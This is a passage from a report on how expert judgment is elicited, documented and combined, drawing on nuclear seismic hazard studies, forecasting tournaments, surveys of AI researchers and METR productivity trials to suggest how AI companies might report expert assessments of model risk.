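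In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, each estimated the earthquake danger to nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The US Geological Survey had advised the NRC that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere on the east coast. The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's average estimates of the yearly probability of strong shaking were far higher than EPRI's.

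Livermore sent its experts written questionnaires, kept their answers anonymous and held no workshops. EPRI put its experts on earthquake sources into teams, each made up of a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. It gave all the teams the same database and held workshops on the data and the competing hypotheses. EPRI's own project team handled ground motion, meaning how strongly the earth would shake at a given distance from an earthquake. Livermore used a panel of five experts for ground motion, and one of them gave estimates well outside the range of the other four.

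A mean is very sensitive to such an expert when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose that four experts put the yearly probability of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{-5} + 10^{-3}}{5} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 1 in 4,800. That is 21 times what four of the five experts believe, while the median is still 1 in 100,000. As with the chemist's 0 for Mythos 5.1, a reader would need the dissenter's reasons to choose between the two figures.

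The outlier was not the whole explanation. The NRC and the Department of Energy found that another important cause was the way Livermore's experts on earthquake sources had estimated how often earthquakes occur. Seismologists describe this with

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

where $N$ is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more, $a$ reflects how active the region is, and $b$ reflects how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Suppose that a region's history fits either $a = 3$ and $b = 0.8$, or $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. Both pairs give one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years. An analyst who treats $a$ and $b$ as unrelated will also combine $a = 4$ with $b = 0.8$, which gives one every year. Each number is reasonable by itself, but the combination is not. A model of AI misuse can go wrong in the same way if an attacker's success at several steps depends on the same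 skill. A report should therefore state whether the experts judged such quantities together or separately. EFSA warns about the problem but refers readers elsewhere for methods of dealing with it.

An early analysis at Livermore traced the dispute to differences in the ground-motion models, the smallest earthquake counted and the treatment of local soil. A National Research Council panel noted that this did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Researchers at Livermore later concluded that the main cause was how the studies had elicited those inputs. According to the panel, correcting for this shrank the differences from orders of magnitude to small factors. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guidelines state that Livermore's mean estimates remained systematically higher for yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range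 that usually contributes most to the earthquake risk at nuclear plants.

### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee's most important conclusion, according to *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), was that estimates of earthquake hazard differed because of procedure, not technical disagreement. The committee designed a procedure for future studies rather than rule on which of the two existing ones was correct.

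The procedure gives people distinct roles. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis, and a resource expert explains a particular set of data or a method. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including any that the evaluator favours. An integrator turns the evaluations into one distribution and takes intellectual responsibility for it. Earlier studies had not made clear who was responsible for the results. Budnitz and colleagues rule out having an analyst combine the experts' numbers mechanically.

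There are four levels of study. The choice among them depends on how much an issue affects the hazard, how complex and disputed it is, and on money, regulatory concern and public perception.

| Level | How the study gathers technical views | Who weighs them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published literature and the integrator's own experience | Technical integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts | Technical integrator |
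| 3 | The integrator brings proponents and resource experts together to debate | Technical integrator |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators questions the proponents and discusses the evidence | Each evaluator, and then a technical facilitator/integrator who combines their views |

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes three workshops for a Level 3 study. At the first, participants identify the important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents challenge one another's models, and at the third, the integrators defend their draft to the reviewers. The NRC prefers not to call this process "expert elicitation" because, in its view, classical elicitation assumes that experts already have the answers, whereas SSHAC participants are supposed to learn from one another and change their minds.

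The aim at every level is to represent the "center, body, and range" of technical opinion, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it and its outer limits. In 1997 this meant the views the wider technical community would hold if it had done the study itself, and Budnitz and colleagues compared the integrator to a pollster. The 2018 guidelines refer instead to "technically defensible interpretations". Integrators must now leave out any interpretation they don't find credible, rather than give it a small weight just to look comprehensive.

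This change matters because even a 1 per cent weight on the high estimate in the example above would double the result, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000. Excluding a badly supported opinion stops it from driving the mean. But an integrator under pressure to produce a low number could also use the rule to remove an inconvenient expert. The NRC's 2012 guidelines say that disliking the results is no reason to exclude an outlier, and the 2018 guidelines require a written justification for every model the integrators reject. An AI company following the same practice would publish the judgments it dropped as well as those it used.

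A peer review panel is supposed to catch such abuses. It follows the study throughout and ends by writing a closure letter on whether the integrators considered the relevant evidence without bias and justified their models. Early involvement lets reviewers correct a bad question before anyone answers it, but it may also make them reluctant to criticise work they helped to shape. The National Research Council panel had this worry about its own review of SSHAC. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for feedback while the committee was still working, the panel agreed only to "arms-length" contact to protect its objectivity. It later credited SSHAC with "substantial contributions" to earthquake hazard analysis.

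A full study is slow. For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, ten experts took about two and a half years to assess the risk from volcanoes. Later panels on other questions about the site had four or five members and took about a year each. Anthropic ruled on two models in September 2026 alone, so no developer could run a study on this scale for every release. The 2018 guidelines treat a large study as a snapshot and use a small "Level 1" study to check whether new evidence requires revising or replacing it. A developer could similarly run a large study when it sets a threshold and a small one before each release.

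### Scrutiny and testing

The decision theorist Roger Cooke, who devised the weighting method in EFSA's guidance, set out principles for the scientific use of expert judgment in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The most important for an outsider is scrutiny, which means that reviewers should be able to see all the data, including the experts' names and assessments, and reproduce the calculations. Cooke also says that organisers should test experts' estimates against observations (empirical control), use a method that encourages experts to state their true opinions (neutrality), and not prejudge the experts before seeing how they perform (fairness). EFSA's coded answers are compatible with the scrutiny principle if reviewers can see which expert gave which answer, even though the public can't.

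Scrutiny also depends on clear language. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gave its authors fixed scales in a 2010 guidance note. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. They must give a traceable account of how they reached the rating. The scales do not show how many authors would have preferred another word. Anthropic's "much less clear judgment" on Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret than the IPCC's terms, because it could mean a 10 per cent chance of error or a 40 per cent one.

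The SSHAC guidelines are not law, and following them does not guarantee that the NRC will accept a study. Companies still have a reason to follow them, because the NRC expects that doing so will shorten its review and make acceptance more likely. In American nuclear licensing, groups representing the public can intervene, and experts with differing views can speak before a licensing board. The SSHAC procedure has been used in this setting since 1997, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011, operators of American reactors used Level 3 studies to reassess the earthquake hazard at their sites. This is good evidence that organisations can document expert judgment in detail even when opponents have a legal opportunity to challenge it.

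There is much less evidence that the documentation leads to better decisions. The NRC expects its procedure to make estimates more stable and longer-lasting, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, and two studies can agree on a wrong answer. The 2018 guidelines say that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, and that such a test would make the study unnecessary. The NRC instead relies on the procedure being followed faithfully and on the peer reviewers' endorsement.

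Cooke's principle of empirical control offers a partial answer. Nobody can check an estimate of an earthquake that happens once in 100,000 years, but organisers can check the same expert's estimates of shaking in earthquakes that instruments have already recorded. Poor results, such as ranges that repeatedly miss the true value, would give outsiders a reason for doubt that they could not get from a description of the procedure, though good results would not prove that the expert is right about the rare earthquake.

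## Experiments on panel choice, question wording and repeated rounds

In 2010, researchers in Melbourne tested 123 specialists in the life sciences on questions of fact (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011, *Expert Status and Performance*). The six workshops, in Australia and New Zealand, each had 13 to 25 people from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, ranging from novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, each participant privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about their subject. Participants then answered five to ten questions to which the organisers already had the answers, for example from unpublished experiments.

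### Panel choice

The participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. Their scores for themselves correlated at 0.85 with the scores their colleagues gave them, although in some workshops most of the people had never met. But the highly rated people did not reliably give better answers. The correlation between a person's standing and their accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round of answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 in the second, and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

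That doesn't prove that reputation is worthless. In a workshop of 13 people, even a correlation of 0.47 can arise by chance, and five questions are a noisy measure of ability. The six second-round correlations average about 0.2 in favour of the better-regarded experts. If this average is real, reputation accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Burgman and colleagues also found that in all but one workshop the group's average answers were about as accurate as those of its best-regarded member, or more accurate. This comparison slightly favours the group, because it uses the individual's answers from before the discussion and the group's from after it.

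A later study of 76 people with knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found no clear link between first-round performance and age, academic title, employer or previous work as an adviser. But the 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, so a minimum requirement for expertise may be useful even if a finer ranking by prestige isn't. Both studies cast doubt on peer nomination, which the organisers of the American particle study used to find their twelve experts, because colleagues are much better at identifying who has a strong reputation than who will be right.

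Organisers can instead choose people with a record of accurate forecasts, such as superforecasters, whose record is mostly on short-term political and economic questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of them specialists in AI. Hadshar and the organisers wrote up the AI results, including the median forecasts.

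| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent of humans die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10 per cent of humans die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

If a regulator set its risk threshold for human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, AI would fall below it on the superforecasters' median estimate and exceed it on the experts', even though both groups answered the same question under the same procedure. Expertise may not be the only difference between the groups. A list of job titles would not show that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

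By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper by the tournament's organisers, compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI. The experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

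The experts did better on these four questions, but all four results may stem from one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

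Expert forecasts of AI have remained too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a later survey on a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the questions, although the questions change over time. An AI company that asks experts whether a model will soon become dangerously capable should expect some of them to underestimate its progress.

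These studies support disclosing who was eligible for the panel, who proposed the names, and what communities the members came from. If the panel mixes specialists with forecasters or company staff, organisers should report each group's results separately. They should also publish any record of the members' past accuracy, or state that they have none.

### Question wording

The largest experiment on wording in this field is a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

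An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the task question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Before the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were only about feasibility.

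The gap is unlikely to be specific to one sample, because it also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents to one of two answer formats. Half gave the number of years until the chance of an event would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines dates of about 2040 and 2057.

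Question wording had a smaller but stranger effect on answers about human extinction. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A different group gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by an inability to control advanced AI, even though this can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. The 2022 survey had produced the same reversal. A third group, asked the first question with a limit of 100 years, also gave a median of 5 per cent.

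Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect among college graduates, whom the tournament's organisers had surveyed separately. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so their effects can't be separated. Grace and colleagues suggest that experts used to working with numbers may be less susceptible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could move an estimate across most risk thresholds.

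Research on geopolitical forecasts found that probability phrases, or scales with too few categories, made forecasts less accurate, according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the benefit of precise numbers was especially large for very rare events. If the lowest category is "below 1 per cent", an expert who puts the probability at 1 in 200 and one who puts it at 1 in 10 million will give the same answer. The research measured the information lost when experts use coarse categories, and more would be lost if readers interpreted the same phrase differently.

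The question format also affects the range an expert gives with an estimate. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, a 2022 article, cites many studies in which people's probabilities and ranges were mostly overconfident. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues developed a four-part question to reduce this overconfidence, and Burgman and colleagues used it in their workshops. Experts answering it state how confident they are that their range contains the truth, as they did in the cybersecurity study of AI misuse. The usual alternative is for the organisers to fix the confidence level in advance.

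With the four-part question, two experts can give the same range but hold very different beliefs. For example, both might give a range of 20 to 60 and a best guess of 40, one with 60 per cent confidence and the other with 90. Burgman and colleagues converted all ranges to a common confidence level of 80 per cent before showing them to the group. If each expert's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the first expert's range becomes about 10 to 70 and the second's about 24 to 56. A published range is therefore very hard to interpret without its confidence level, and a converted range also needs a note on the assumed distribution.

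Organisers can also introduce wording errors when they report the experts' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts who answer a series of surveys. For one question, they predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The organisers first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the description after criticism. An expert could expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose the scenario while being nearly certain it would not happen.

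An AI company should therefore publish each question exactly as the experts saw it, with the answer format, any examples or instructions, and the preceding questions. This includes questions about thresholds such as CB-2. Asking whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist is like asking about an occupation, and experts might answer differently if the company asked about each of the specialist's tasks instead.

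### Repeated rounds

In the discussion stage of the IDEA procedure, experts see one another's private first answers, clarify the question and challenge one another's evidence. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine the second answers. The experts don't have to agree, and the private second round lets a dissenter keep an unpopular view without defending it again.

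The 2010 workshops followed the same steps up to the second private answer. Average accuracy improved after the discussion in all six workshops. In a 13-person workshop on frog biology, several of the most experienced participants improved so much that the correlation between standing and accuracy rose from −0.19 to 0.47. These participants may have known more from the start but misunderstood some of the questions.

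The cause of the improvement is less clear. No group answered twice without seeing anyone else's estimates, so some of the gain could have come from a second look at the questions. In two workshops, half of the participants saw the other estimates but did not discuss them, and Burgman and colleagues report that leaving these people out made no important difference to the results. The experiment is good evidence that feedback, discussion and revision together improve estimates, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes or whether a third or fourth round would help.

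Forecasters can still disagree after long discussion. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because any embarrassment from being proved wrong was decades away. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

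In 2023 the organisers recruited a smaller group of 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and had them exchange arguments for eight weeks. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of outside events, such as the increased attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Without their explanations, a reader might have attributed the change to the discussion.

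A panel can also seem to converge because people leave. About 51 per cent of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. If the experts who left had different views from those who stayed, the group's result would have changed without anyone changing their mind. In a panel of 20, for example, 16 members might put a risk at 1 per cent and four at 20 per cent, for a mean of 4.8 per cent. If the four leave before the second round, the mean falls to 1 per cent, and the organisers can report full agreement.

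None of these experiments measured how often dissenters change their answers because of social pressure rather than persuasion. To look for signs of such pressure, outsiders need each expert's answer from every round, identified by a code if necessary, as well as the number of experts who dropped out and their earlier answers. The organisers should also state what feedback the experts saw between rounds and ask anyone who changes an answer substantially to give a short reason.

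### Judging one's own work

AI companies sometimes ask people how much a model helped with a piece of work, as Anthropic asked its graders about Claude Mythos 5.2. To answer, people have to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that people can be bad at this.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial measured

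$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Before starting, the programmers forecast a value of −24 per cent. After finishing, they believed that it had been −20 per cent. The measured value was +19 per cent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39, which means that AI had slowed them down. Economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result did even worse, at −39 and −38 per cent.

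The programmers recorded their own working time for each task, and the measured result came from those records, but they misjudged the difference AI had made. They had just done dozens of hours of work under both conditions, which is more direct experience than most people who assess an AI model have.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and 4 per cent less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

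Even these figures are unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the real benefit was larger. The update revises the estimate of AI's effect on speed, but it doesn't show that programmers have become better at estimating that effect. METR knows of no study other than the first trial that compared the estimated and measured effects for the same people.

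In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR (2026) asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be correct, since a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week even though the chart adds little to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the figures may not represent technical workers in general.

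METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR criticizes existing staff surveys for asking about speed, and advises AI companies to ask about value instead. It also advises them to question managers or productivity researchers before individual employees.

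A company that relies on such estimates should disclose whether people were judging their own work, whether they estimated speed or value, and what alternative they were told to imagine. It should also say whether anyone compared the estimates with measured results, even for a small sample of tasks.

### From known answers to rare catastrophes

Some of the evidence on wording and panel choice comes from questions about human extinction, so it applies well to catastrophes. Answers of 2 per cent and 1 in 30 million can't both be right, which shows that the method is unreliable even when the true probability is unknown. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

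The evidence that discussion improves accuracy is harder to apply. Burgman and colleagues used questions with known answers, and a participant could have seen similar data or remembered a relevant study. No participant has comparable knowledge of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts also learn best from quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasters get. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

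The tournament's organisers tried to work around this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts on questions that resolve after 2030. The fifth of participants who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among AI experts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent for the whole group and 0.24 per cent for the top fifth, which was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who often know one another and discuss forecasts together. The score may therefore have measured familiarity with the group more than ability to forecast the future.

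There is also no simple correction for bias. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research finding that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, which might be a reason to lower a panel's estimate of catastrophe. But the tournament's participants gave low probabilities to advances in AI that then happened. If their estimates of catastrophe depend on how soon they expect powerful AI, lowering those estimates could make them less accurate.

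Past accuracy is of limited help in deciding how to weight experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk, so weighting experts by accuracy would not have clearly favoured either side. Rare events also provide very little information about who is more accurate. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1 per cent chance of happening this year, and another gives each a 1 per cent chance. If none of them happens, the evidence favours the first expert by only about 2.5 to 1, because that outcome had a 90 per cent chance if the first expert was right and a 37 per cent chance if the second was.

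A company that cites its experts' track record should say what kinds of events they predicted, how far ahead, and how many were rare. The next large group of tournament questions, including several on AI, will resolve in 2030 and will give a better idea of whether forecasters who are accurate over a few years tend to hold any particular view of the risk by 2100.

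## How answers are combined, and how much the rule matters

Suppose a company will release a model only if its experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophe below 1 per cent. Its five experts answer 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent. The mean of these answers is 2.28 per cent and the median is 0.3 per cent, so the company must hold the model back if it uses the mean but can release it if it uses the median. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell that the decision depended on how the answers were combined.

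### Four rules for the same five answers

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

This rule suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. High answers dominate the result. Here, the fifth expert's answer makes up 88 per cent of the total. If the other four answers stayed the same, any fifth answer of 3.59 per cent or more would block the release.

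The median is the middle answer. If $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest of an odd number of answers, then

$$\tilde p = p_{((n+1)/2)}$$

When the number of answers is even, organisers usually take the mean of the middle two. Even if the fifth expert had said 100 per cent, the median would still be 0.3. This protects the result against a careless or strategic answer, but it gives a well-founded warning no more influence than a careless one.

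The geometric mean of odds works with ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The rule multiplies the experts' odds, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{\bar o}{1+\bar o}$$

For the five experts this gives about 0.32 per cent. The rule uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities that an event will and won't happen may not add up to 1. If two experts give the event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.0995, as *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) shows. Their probabilities that it won't happen are 0.99 and 0.01, so the geometric mean of those is also 0.0995. With odds, both combined probabilities are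 0.5.

Very low answers affect this rule much more than they affect the mean. If the first expert had said 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.32 to 0.13 per cent, while the mean would barely change. A single answer of zero makes the result zero. Very low answers can also depend heavily on how the organisers ask the question, as the college graduates' 1 in 30 million suggests.

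| Rule | All five experts | Without the lowest answer | Without the highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.28% | 2.85% | 0.35% |
| Median | 0.30% | 0.65% | 0.20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.76% | 0.13% |

Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who have done well on questions with known answers:

$$p_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

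With equal weights of $1/n$, this is the mean. If the fifth expert has weight $w_5$ and the other four share the rest equally, the result reaches 1 per cent once $w_5$ is about 6.7 per cent, a third of an equal share. The company's decision would then depend on how well that expert had done in a test.

"Average" is also ambiguous when experts give ranges. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 45 to 55, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke warn that averaging the ends produces overconfident results, and in 18 of 33 studies the averaged ranges would have failed a standard statistical test of accuracy. A report should therefore state what the organisers averaged.

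### Cooke's method

Cooke's method, one of the three in EFSA's guidance, derives the weights from seed questions about quantities. For each question, an expert gives three values and believes that the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below them. The three values create four intervals, which should contain the true answers with probabilities $q = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ questions, the organisers work out the share $s_k$ of true answers that fell into each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines the calibration score as

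$$C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \;\ge\; 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{q_k}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

If an expert answered ten seed questions and all ten true answers fell inside their 90 per cent ranges, five above their medians and five below, they would score 0.55. A second expert, with six of the ten true answers outside their ranges, three above and three below, would score 0.0018, about 300 times less.

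The information score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{r_{ik}}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the share of the scale for question $i$ that the expert's $k$th interval covers. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretched to include the true answer if necessary, and organisers usually extend it by a tenth at each end. An expert whose 90 per cent range sits in the middle of the scale and covers half of it scores about 0.37. If the range covers only a tenth, the score is about 1.76. The second score is only about five times the first, so calibration usually matters far more than information in setting the weights.

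Each expert's weight, before the organisers rescale the weights to add up to 1, is

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

The cut-off $\alpha$ removes badly calibrated experts. Cooke includes it so that, over many questions, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. This requirement doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so the organisers try different values and keep the one that gives the combined answer the highest score on the seed questions. The process often gives zero weight even to experts with good scores. Cooke says this doesn't amount to rejecting them, because a smaller group already captures their input. But a dissenter with zero weight has no effect on the published figure, so the organisers should say whom the cut-off removed. Cooke (2008) acknowledges in *Response to discussants*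 that some practitioners set the cut-off low enough to keep everyone.

### The track record of performance weights

Researchers have tested the method on Delft University of Technology's database of expert panels. The database began with 45 studies carried out by 2006, with panels of 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes that comparison for measuring success with the method's own score and for using the same seed questions that had determined the weights.

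A fairer test would compare the combined answers with the truth on the questions the panel was set up to answer, but that truth rarely becomes known. Researchers instead calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

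Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but argued that the test is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question raises the relative weight of the experts who got it wrong, which gives them more influence over the prediction for that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert had put the chance of heads at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, so they have equal weight. When one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of heads becomes $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, which leaves 0.32 for the removed tail, compared with 0.5 when all the data are used.

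The objection is valid, but the example exaggerates the problem because the two experts are exactly tied. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically several hundred thousand times the worst expert's. Removing a question can change a score by a factor of three or more, which is seldom enough to reverse a gap of that size. The bias could still matter when good experts have similar scores.

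Cooke ran a different test on the 13 readable studies that had at least 16 seed questions. He split each study's questions into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of at least that many wins by chance as 0.0012, but this is the figure for 21 wins. For 20 it is 0.0047, which is still strong evidence if the comparisons are independent, but they aren't fully independent because each study supplied two of them with the same experts.

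Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tested nearly every way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies. By Colson and Cooke's account, performance weights did better in 45 of them. They also produced a median closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions, which is useful evidence because closeness to the truth isn't part of Cooke's score. But the predictions reuse the same few thousand answers, and Cooke mentions an earlier experiment in which the two methods' medians did about equally well.

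Colson and Cooke applied the same approach to 33 newer studies, on subjects such as volcanoes, melting ice sheets and invasive carp. When they used four-fifths of the seed questions to set the weights, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies. The difference varied widely. Performance weights scored about seven times as high as equal weights in a study of human error among flight crews, but less than half as high in one on surgical procedures.

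On the questions held back for testing, performance weights had about three-quarters of the calibration score of equal weights, but twice the information score. Their combined score was higher because their answers were narrower, though somewhat less reliable. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, given how much these scores vary within a panel. That loss is harder to accept in an estimate of catastrophic risk, because a distribution that is too narrow can leave out the extreme outcomes the company is worried about.

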